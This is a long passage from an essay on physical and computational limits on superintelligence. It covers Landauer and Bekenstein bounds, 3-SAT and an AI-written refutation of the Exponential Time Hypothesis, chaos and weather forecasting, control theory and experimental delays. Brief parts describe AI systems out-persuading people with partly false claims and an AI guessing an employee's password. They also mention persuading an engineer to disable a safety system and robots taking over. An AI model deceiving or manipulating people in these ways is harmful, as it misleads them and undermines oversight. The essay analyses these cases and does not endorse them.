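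In present chips, heat grows roughly in proportion to computation. Zhu and Zhu write as if it always must, but reversible computing shows that no physical law requires it. They also discuss moving data centres into space, where heat can escape only by radiation. A flat panel at 300 kelvin radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a station using as much power as Colossus 2 would need roughly a square kilometre of panels.

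Away from the Earth, the limits on heat and power are much higher. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 kelvin. Sandberg calculated that a shell of collectors around the Sun would get the most erasures from its light at about 6 kelvin, because each erasure takes less energy at lower temperatures. A shell that cold would be 629 light-hours from the Sun, more than a hundred times as far out as Neptune, and a message from one side to the other would take over seven weeks. He considers it far too large to be practical.

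### The distance to each bound

An H100 GPU performs about 10¹⁸ gate operations a second and weighs roughly a kilogram. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so it stores about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits per kilogram.

| Bound | What it allows | Present technology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 300,000 km a second | 200,000 km a second in optical fibre | 1.5 times |
| Waste heat, for one degree of warming | 6 × 10¹⁴ watts | 5 × 10¹⁰ watts in data centres | About 10⁴ |
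| Landauer at 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ gate operations per joule | About 2.5 × 10⁵ |
| One bit per atom | 10²⁵ bits per kg | 3 × 10¹⁶ bits per kg | About 3 × 10⁸ |
| Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer | 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kg | 10¹⁸ | About 10²² |
| Bekenstein, 1 kg in a litre | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits | 3 × 10¹⁶ bits | About 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Bremermann, 1 kg | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second | 10¹⁸ | About 10³² |
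| Margolus–Levitin, 1 kg turned to energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second | 10¹⁸ | About 5 × 10³² |

The largest gaps come from the bounds that matter least in practice, since reaching them would take a machine nobody could contain or control. This is why Markov found limits from basic physics too loose to help chip designers. The gap in energy efficiency is more informative because the limit assumes only room temperature and ordinary erasure. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in about 36 years, and reversible circuits could in principle exceed it. Signal delay, by contrast, has almost no room for improvement. A superintelligence could shorten its wires, but it couldn't send a message across the Atlantic much faster than we do now.

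## What extra computation can and cannot buy

If chips became 250,000 times more efficient, which would bring them close to Landauer's minimum, a data centre could do 250,000 times as much computing on the same power. For a task like sorting records, it could then handle a list nearly 250,000 times as long. The same gain would help very little with other tasks, where the work may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, the necessary facts may be missing, or small errors may grow too fast.

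### Problems that grow exponentially

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The solver must find values that make every clause true, or show that none exist. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

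Better methods don't check every combination. The best guaranteed method in practical use of theory takes roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables, which is well within reach. But this is still exponential growth. With 250,000 times more computation, the solver could add only

ln 250,000 / ln 1.307 ≈ 46

variables to the largest puzzle it can be sure of solving.

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents believed it. Nobody has proved it, so it is not yet an established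 limit.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written proof that it is false. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues list the two papers as "candidate refutations".

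OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the proof-checking software Lean accepted it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the work but warned against treating their involvement as certification. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* still described both proofs as awaiting independent verification.

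Specialists quickly became confident that the hypothesis was false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch writes with Lance Fortnow, called it "toast" two days after OpenAI's announcement, although the post's author had not checked the proof himself. By then two other computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (November 2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues treated the hypothesis as false and worked out what should replace it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) said more cautiously that the AI companies' papers "claim to refute" it. On 28 November the consultant John Cook described another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Given the Lean check and the later proofs, the hypothesis is very probably false.

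The new methods solve 3-SAT in

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, log log *n* is 4.3 and √(log *n*) is 4.5. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. The older 1.307ⁿ method already brings it down to 386,000.

The new methods do eventually beat the older ones, because the fraction keeps shrinking as *n* grows. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a puzzle has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For sparse puzzles with one clause per variable, Majdoddin's improved version gets ahead at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, while the original needed 2³³⁸⁵⁸. Lloyd estimates that the whole universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, so no computer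 could even read a puzzle with 2⁴²⁰ (about 10¹²⁶) clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the crossover point is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proved that, under a simplified model of the running time, no method in a class that includes Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still follow, with slightly smaller exponents, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. This conjecture rules out only methods that take 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps or fewer on inputs of length *L*, for any fixed ε above zero.

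An AI system refuted a hypothesis that experts had trusted as a limit for 27 years, but the result doesn't make any puzzle that anyone will ever face easier to solve. The hypothesis was a conjecture, as is P ≠ NP. A superintelligence might refute P ≠ NP too, perhaps with a method that works in practice.

### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

Some people have argued from complexity theory that AI will never become very powerful. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses a version by the technologist Ramez Naam, which supposes that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% of the AI's own level. Each generation would be a smaller advance than the last, and self-improvement would gradually stop.

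Branwen replies that Naam assumes fixed resources. A capable system could obtain more hardware, spend longer on the problem, or build on its existing design. The exponent is also a guess, since nobody knows how hard it is to design a better mind.

Branwen's broader objection is that complexity results usually concern the exact best answer in the worst case. The courier's problem of finding the shortest round trip is as hard as 3-SAT in this sense. Yet people have found the exact best route through 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, the owners of a warehouse robot with poor vision can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

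Chess and Go are even better examples. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Machines still beat us at both games, because a player can win without playing perfectly, as long as it plays better than its opponent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, similarly argues that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to take over the world.

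Encryption is different, because a nearly correct key is useless. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A data centre using as much power as Colossus 2, and running at Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased, could erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. If testing a key took only one erasure, the data centre would need about 36 years to try every 128-bit key and about 10⁴⁰ years to try every 256-bit key.

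These figures apply only to an attacker who has to guess the key. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible for any cipher in common use, and an attacker may not need one. Branwen lists how the US National Security Agency got around encryption: it intercepted computers in the post and altered them, tapped cables between data centres, and obtained keys by theft or court order.

### Approximating physics

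Science also has exponential problems. The blogger titotal, who played Stockfish at odds and works in computational physics, gives an example from that field. A semiconductor's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In principle anyone can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century.

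The trouble is that every electron affects every other. Suppose the calculation divides space into 10 points in each of three directions, so that each electron has 10³ possible positions. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, the number of combined positions is

(10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An exact calculation by this route is hopeless for any computer that known physics allows.

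Physicists use approximations instead. A simple one called LDA treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform soup, and its cost grows as the cube of their number. A better one, GW, grows as the fourth power. titotal supposes a supercomputer that takes one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
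| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Neither method's computation grows exponentially, but the GW calculation on 10,000 electrons is still out of reach. The extra computation also improves accuracy only to a limited extent. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two, while the most careful version of GW is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. When titotal wrote in 2023, no practical method could guarantee 1% accuracy for every material.

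titotal concludes that nobody can simply assume a superintelligence would find good enough approximations, because mathematics may not contain any. That is fair, but neither does the record show that today's approximations are near the best. titotal couldn't rule out large gains from machine learning, and in 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network to supply the part of such calculations that physicists had previously approximated by hand. It predicted the energy that holds small molecules together about as accurately as good experiments measure it. Quantum computers may also help, since they can represent many electrons without listing every combination.

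titotal adds that even an exact solution of the equation would be for ideal silicon. To predict the band gap of a particular lump, the solver must also know its impurities, pressure and temperature. No amount of calculation supplies these. Somebody has to measure them.

### The best possible learner

AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build, shows how much could be learned from data with unlimited computation. It gives each hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write down a starting weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. As observations arrive, it drops the hypotheses they contradict.

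If the world follows fixed rules that a program of *K* bits can reproduce, a learner that always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it makes at most *K* mistakes, however long it watches. Each mistake at least halves the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half of it and are discarded. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true program has that weight and is never discarded.

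Genewein and colleagues explain that no learner makes fewer prediction errors than Solomonoff induction when errors are averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. A learner that already knew the physics of our world could make fewer errors here, but it would have to get that knowledge from somewhere else. If the world contains real randomness, every learner will keep making errors, as it would when predicting the flips of a fair coin.

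AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world it studies, because it can't be computed and so isn't among its own hypotheses. Some programs approximate it, but in the brute-force versions, the computation needed for each equal gain in intelligence grows rapidly.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence, as an ideal learner, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

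titotal replied in 2023 that three frames would not let it deduce general relativity, or even Newton's law of gravity. A rough calculation supports this. With 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by less than one part in a billion, which over that distance is about 10⁻¹¹ metres. This is smaller than an atom, and a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames contain no evidence for one theory over the other. They also fit a much simpler rule, that things on this screen speed up as they move down.

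Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than it sounds, because AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, before it has seen any frames. The weight it gives relativity is what matters. If relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than the simple rule, its initial weight is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰, and frames that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change that ratio.

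The story's larger point, that people use data wastefully, is easier to defend. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts before Einstein explained why in 1915. A better thinker might have explained it sooner, but would still have needed the observations of Mercury or something equally informative. titotal also points out that the dispute hardly matters for a system with internet access, which could look up general relativity.

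Looking things up doesn't help with facts that nobody recorded. titotal imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then gets one guess at the employee's password. A password of ten random characters, drawn from 26 letters and ten digits, has 36¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. Even if the chat reduced these by a factor of a million, the chance of a correct guess would still be about one in four billion.

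People rarely choose random passwords, so a real attacker would do far better starting with common ones. But suppose the AI learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and that a stranger named the cat twenty years ago. The mutual information between the chat and the name, the number of bits one reveals about the other, is close to zero. The AI can guess popular cat names, as anyone could, but a cleverer system would ask the employee about childhood pets.

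### Errors that double

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. At first the new run followed the old one, but after a couple of simulated months the two looked nothing alike.

Systems that behave like this are chaotic, which means that small differences grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in the starting measurement and λ the rate of growth. After a time *t* the error is δe^(λ*t*). If Δ is the largest error that leaves a prediction useful, the prediction fails when δe^(λ*t*) = Δ, and therefore at

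*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon depends on measurement error only through a logarithm, so better instruments extend it very slowly. Errors grow at rate λ and double every (ln 2)/λ, so measuring a thousand times more precisely (about 2¹⁰) extends the horizon by only about ten doubling times.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests how much longer predictions stay accurate when the starting error is smaller. Its example squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats with the result once a second. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, predictions stayed accurate for 49 seconds. With an error a million times smaller, they lasted 74 seconds. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which implies that errors double every 1.25 seconds. The paper takes the Planck length, which is 10²⁵ times smaller than the first error, to be the finest possible measurement. At that precision,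 the same doubling rate gives 153 seconds of accurate prediction, about three times the original 49 and almost exactly what the paper found.

The paper argues that the point of intelligence is to predict and plan, and that superintelligent machines may therefore be only slightly more capable than people, if at all. This doesn't follow, because seeing further ahead is only one thing that better thinking could provide, and even a small lead can matter a lot. The paper itself notes that a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

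Heninger and Johnson used chaos in a more careful argument. Their main illustration is a pinball bouncing between round pins. If the ball hits a pin of radius *R* at a point δ away from where the player expected, the surface there faces a direction that differs by an angle of about δ/*R*. The rebound turns by twice that angle, so by the time the ball has travelled a distance *L* to the next pin, it is off by roughly 2*L*δ/*R*. When the gap is two and a half times the radius of a pin, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes after 12 bounces

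5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

or about the size of a pin. They conclude that nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces.

The limit of 12 bounces assumes that the player can measure the ball's position to the width of an atom. Quantum mechanics allows an object as heavy as a pinball to have a much more definite position, down to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres over a tenth of a second. Putting this into the formula gives about 22 bounces. So measuring ten million times more precisely would not quite double the horizon, even if nothing else disturbed the ball.

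Chaos matters most where errors grow quickly. The planets move chaotically, but errors in their predicted positions take millions of years to grow substantially, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Heninger and Johnson also point out that chaos often leaves averages predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January. In some systems, even the averages shift unpredictably.

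There is evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it doesn't settle whether the brain as a whole does. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to predict exactly how somebody will react, and so to manipulate them precisely over a long time. But a salesman doesn't need to predict a customer's exact words to make a sale, and an agent that can keep intervening may be able to steer a chaotic system without forecasting far ahead.

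### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The formula sets no upper limit on the forecast horizon. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day and a half, measurements ten times as precise would add about five days, and each further tenfold improvement would add another five. In 1969 Lorenz argued that greater precision extends real weather forecasts by less than this, because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of one cloud can double within an hour, while an error in a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days to double.

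In his calculation, halving the size of a disturbance multiplies the time it takes to spoil the next larger scale by about 0.63. Suppose the last step, from large weather systems to the whole globe, takes five days. The steps before it take 3.2 days, 2 days, 1.2 days and so on, and even an infinite number of them add up to only

5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Better instruments extend weather forecasts by measuring smaller scales, but each further refinement adds less time than the last. Lorenz put the limit for the largest weather patterns at a little over two weeks, and later work with far more detailed models found a similar limit. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues found that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would add up to five days of useful forecasts, for a total of about fifteen, and that further reductions would add little.

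Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For forecasts starting twice a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's output matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than a seasonal average for more than 30 days.

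Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions with knowledge of the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The experiment shows that GraphCast has starting states that lead to roughly the right weather a month later, but not that anyone could find them in advance. GraphCast's starting state also contains at least ten million numbers, so adjusting them may have compensated for faults in the program as well as errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting conditions to another program, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked four days into the forecast. This means some of the adjustments were real corrections, but much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

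Programs of this kind may also be less chaotic than the atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting states that differed by tiny amounts. In models built from the equations of physics, such differences grow very fast at first, as Lorenz's argument requires. In Pangu-Weather they did not, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that perfect measurements make the weather predictable without limit. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like the physical models. If GraphCast shares this fault, a skilful forecast at 30 days is better evidence of how GraphCast behaves than of how predictable the atmosphere is.

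The two-week limit for day-by-day weather forecasts therefore still looks sound, though it rests on models rather than a proof. Useful forecasts now run to about ten days, so there is some room for improvement. AI has already reduced the computing needed, with programs that run in minutes on a single chip and match or beat physical models that need a supercomputer.

### Forecasting and persuasion

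Unlike most claims about ceilings, Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about political forecasting and about persuading people against their own interests are open to experiment.

A forecasting score shows what a ceiling looks like. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance. A forecaster who says 80% scores, on average,

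0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

and nobody who has the same information can do better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.17. The room for improvement between a fairly good forecast and a perfect one is tiny, and luck easily hides it. Over 60 independent questions like this one, the better forecaster would finish ahead only about 79% of the time.

In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with about 60 questions. It came fourth that autumn. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a larger, ongoing test in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would catch up in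 late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

These results suggest that machines will not stay well behind trained people, but they are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not get far ahead. A system that finishes among the best human entrants could still be close to a ceiling just above them. Evidence against the prediction would be a system that keeps improving after it has passed the best teams. Tournament questions also leave out much of what makes foresight valuable, because the organisers choose them, whereas a strategist has to work out which questions to ask.

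The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the prediction. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The ceiling for this last task must be at least as high as the AI systems' performance, so the canvassers were far below it.

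An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests where the advantage comes from. In 2025 they had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. Using ten times as much computation to train a model increased the shift by only about 1.6 percentage points, but further training aimed at persuasion increased it by as much as half. The most persuasive systems packed their replies with factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false than in the replies of less persuasive systems.

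Neither experiment tests quite what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Donors give up money, but most of them approve of the cause, so persuading them is very different from persuading an engineer to disable a safety system. Participants have also agreed to the conversation, whereas a target outside the laboratory can leave, ask a friend or report the attempt. But someone with harmful aims could approach millions of people at once and would need only a few to agree.

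## Limits on controlling the world

A driver can't predict every gust of wind on a motorway but stays in lane by watching the road and correcting. This takes much less foresight than planning the whole drive in advance, but it requires observations, a way to act on them, and time, all of which have physical limits.

### How much an agent has to observe

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who also designed the one-kilogram computer, worked out how much observation control requires. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure a system's disorder by its entropy,

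*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each state the system might be in. For *N* equally likely states, this comes to log₂ *N* bits. Controlling a system means bringing it from many possible states into a few, so it always involves lowering the entropy. That isn't always enough, since a car that is certain to be in the ditch also has low entropy. Their result is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

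An agent's ability to reduce a system's disorder is limited by Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*). Here Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction the agent achieves by observing the system and then acting, and Δ*H*(open) is the most it could achieve by acting without observing. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the observation and the system's state, in bits. Each bit of information gained by observing therefore removes at most one bit of disorder beyond what blind action could remove.

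Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of eight cups on a turntable, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The agent can only rotate the turntable. If it does this without knowing where the ball is, the ball is still equally likely to be in any of the eight places, and its entropy stays at 3 bits. A sensor that reports whether the ball is in the first four places or the last four gives the agent one bit. If the ball is in the last four, the agent rotates the turntable by four places. The ball is then certainly in the first four, and its entropy has fallen to 2 bits. To bring the ball to one chosen place, the agent needs all three bits.

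A faulty sensor supplies less information. If the ball can be in either of two places and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, each reading carries about 0.53 bits. An agent that acts on the reading leaves the ball in the wrong place 10% of the time, so about 0.47 bits of entropy remain. Entropy has fallen from one bit by exactly the 0.53 bits the sensor supplied, so a more intelligent agent with the same sensor could remove no more.

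An agent can exert a lot of control over a system without observing it if its action brings different starting states to the same end state. For example, if a ball is loose in a tray and the agent tilts the tray, the ball rolls to the lowest corner wherever it started. This removes all the uncertainty about the ball's position. The lost disorder ends up as heat in the surroundings, in line with Landauer's principle.

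Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later made the blind term more precise. It must be the largest reduction in uncertainty that blind action could achieve from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Lever A moves a ball in slot 2 to slot 1 and does nothing otherwise. Lever B moves a ball in slot 3 or 4 to slot 1, a ball in slot 1 to slot 3, and a ball in slot 2 to slot 4. Pulling either lever blindly leaves 1.5 bits, a reduction of 0.5. An agent that learns which half the ball is in, which is one bit of information, can always put the ball in slot 1 by choosing the right lever. That removes 2 bits, which is more than 0.5 + 1. The bound still holds because lever A removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in slot 1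 or 2, so the blind term is 1 bit, and adding the one bit the agent learned gives 2.

When an agent measures a system repeatedly, only new information helps it reduce the system's entropy. A second thermometer next to the first, for example, adds very little. According to *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008), a series of overlapping measurements reduces entropy less than the same number of independent ones.

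The bound rules out detailed control of very disordered things. A litre of air at room temperature has an entropy of about 8 × 10²³ bits. A sensor that collected a trillion bits a second would take about 25,000 years to collect that many. Each molecule changes course billions of times a second, so the readings would be out of date almost immediately. But a thermostat can keep the same litre of air at 20 °C by using one bit every few minutes to turn a heater on or off.

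Living cells face a similar limit, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. A cell uses chemical signals to keep the number of its molecules steady, and the number of signals limits how steady it can be. In 2010 Ioannis Lestas and his colleagues found that the random variation falls at best with the fourth root of the number of signals, so halving the variation takes at least 2⁴ = 16 times as many signals.

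### Steering a chaotic system

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how the sensitivity of chaotic systems can be used to control them. Small disturbances have large effects in these systems, so small, well-chosen pushes do too. A chaotic system keeps passing close to states or cycles that it would stay in forever if nothing disturbed it. The method is to wait until the system comes near one of these and then hold it there with tiny adjustments.

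Touchette and Lloyd tried the method on a simple equation that biologists use as a crude model of an animal population:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is the population as a share of its maximum, and *r* measures how fast the animals breed. With *r* = 3.7825 the population fluctuates chaotically, but if *x* were exactly 1 − 1/*r* ≈ 0.7356, it would stay there. Close to that point, each step multiplies an error by 2 − *r* ≈ −1.78. At that rate, an error of 0.01 would pass 0.5 within seven steps.

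To control the population, they changed *r* slightly at each step, by seven times the current error. A small change in *r* alters the next value of *x* by about 0.194 times as much, so each step now multiplies the error by

−1.78 + 7 × 0.194 ≈ −0.42

After ten steps, an error of 0.01 shrinks to less than two millionths, and *r* never changes by more than about 2%. In the simulation, the control ran from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned as soon as the control was off.

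The entropy bound implies that, to stop errors from growing 1.78-fold per step, the agent needs at least log₂ 1.78 ≈ 0.83 bits of new information each step, or 83 bits over 100 steps. Forecasting 100 steps ahead at the same error growth rate also takes 83 bits, but the forecaster needs all of them in the first measurement, which would have to be accurate to about one part in 10²⁵. The agent can gather them gradually with a much cruder instrument.

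Some chaotic systems can be controlled, which is a good reply to the argument that chaos makes superior intelligence useless. Control also works outside simulations. In 1990, experimenters controlled a chaotic laboratory system without equations for it, and switched it between two rhythms at will.

To use this method, though, the agent has to wait for the system to come near the target, and Ott and his colleagues list the length of this wait and the effect of noise among the main difficulties. The agent also needs something it can adjust and has to keep observing the system. It can hold the system only in patterns that the system already has.

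More complicated systems are harder to control. The population is described by one number, while errors in the atmosphere can grow in a vast number of independent ways, and an agent would have to observe and counteract all those that matter to its goal. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the entropy approach to chaotic systems with many variables, but an agent that knew how much information it needed would still need the sensors and machinery to gather and use it, and nobody has steered a hurricane.

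Societies may be easier to influence than hurricanes because people constantly report on themselves and respond to messages. A political campaign doesn't have to forecast an election a year ahead if it can poll voters every week and change its advertisements. But this requires access to voters all year, and the campaign's opponents are adjusting too.

### The cost of delay

An agent that corrects errors still has to predict as far ahead as its own delay, because the error grows before the correction arrives. In the population example, a delay of ten steps lets an error grow about 320-fold. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) dealt with systems that change too fast for the original method by calculating each adjustment one or more cycles early. This works only while the forecast for those cycles is good.

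The speed of light makes some delays unavoidable. When a metre-long stick is balanced on end, a small tilt grows as e^(*t*/0.26), with *t* in seconds. A controller on the opposite side of the Earth, connected by optical fibre, would face a round-trip delay of about 0.2 seconds, in which the tilt roughly doubles. A good controller could probably still keep the stick upright. From the Moon, the round trip takes 2.56 seconds, and the tilt would grow nearly 20,000-fold, so no intelligence there could keep the stick upright if anything kept disturbing it.

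But this limit applies only if the controller stays on the Moon. A small computer next to the stick could balance it easily, and software can be copied to wherever it is needed. Signal delay therefore affects how a large system organises itself much more than what it can do on Earth.

### Experiments at the world's pace

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* names five factors that would limit even a very powerful AI:

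1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, so experiments on them do too.
2. **The need for data.** More intelligence doesn't help much when nobody has collected the relevant facts.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic or tangled for anyone to predict much better than people already can.
4. **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits slow things down.
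5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold acceleration, which sounds modest for minds that might think 10,000 times faster than ours. He didn't derive the figure this way, but a standard formula shows how a small amount of waiting could produce it. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting that thought can't shorten, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

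1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *w* = 10% and *s* = 10,000, this is 9.99. Infinitely fast thought would raise it only to 10.

The share *w* can change, however, because a good experimenter can arrange to wait less. Suppose the best setting for some process is one of a million possible temperatures, and each test takes a day and shows only whether the temperature was too high or too low. Running one test a day halves the range each day, so the search takes 20 days. Running 99 tests at once cuts the range to a hundredth each day, so the search takes three days, since 100³ is a million. The experimenter still can't finish in an hour, because the second day's tests depend on the first day's results.

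Genewein and colleagues call this kind of delay the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI might propose new laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions or the movement of heavy objects involved. They connect this delay to the possibility that systems trained on human writing can't form truly new concepts by themselves. They consider it highly improbable that a present-day model trained on just as much text, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge, would reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts from raw observations, its own improvement could slow to the pace of experimental science. Making better chips also takes physical work, which would slow it further. They present this as an open question.

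Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less delay. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from their book's online supplement, they argue that developing new technology is mostly a matter of thinking, and that the testing phase needn't be very long. A mind 10,000 times faster than ours would have the equivalent of nine years to think during an eight-hour experiment, so it could prepare for every likely result and waste few tests. But they call this a guess, and the delay would depend on the technology. For example, faster thinking wouldn't shorten the wait to see whether a drug has worked on a slow-growing tumour.

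### How fast an automated industry could grow

An agent that wants to change the world on a large scale also has to build things. This takes energy, materials and, above all, machines, and existing machines have to make the new ones.

A rough estimate of how long industry would take to double comes from comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using plant and equipment worth about $5.4 trillion. If all that output were new plant and equipment, the stock would double in

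5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This estimate is too optimistic because factories depend on mines, power stations and roads, which would also have to double, but it is also too pessimistic because better management could get more from the same machines. A fully automated industry could plausibly double in about a year, though several years would not be surprising. The number of industrial robots in the world recently took about six years to double.

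The pace of construction varies widely between projects. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. In 2024, xAI set up its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building. Chip factories are harder to build, but the Memphis project suggests that much of the usual construction time is due to habit and paperwork.

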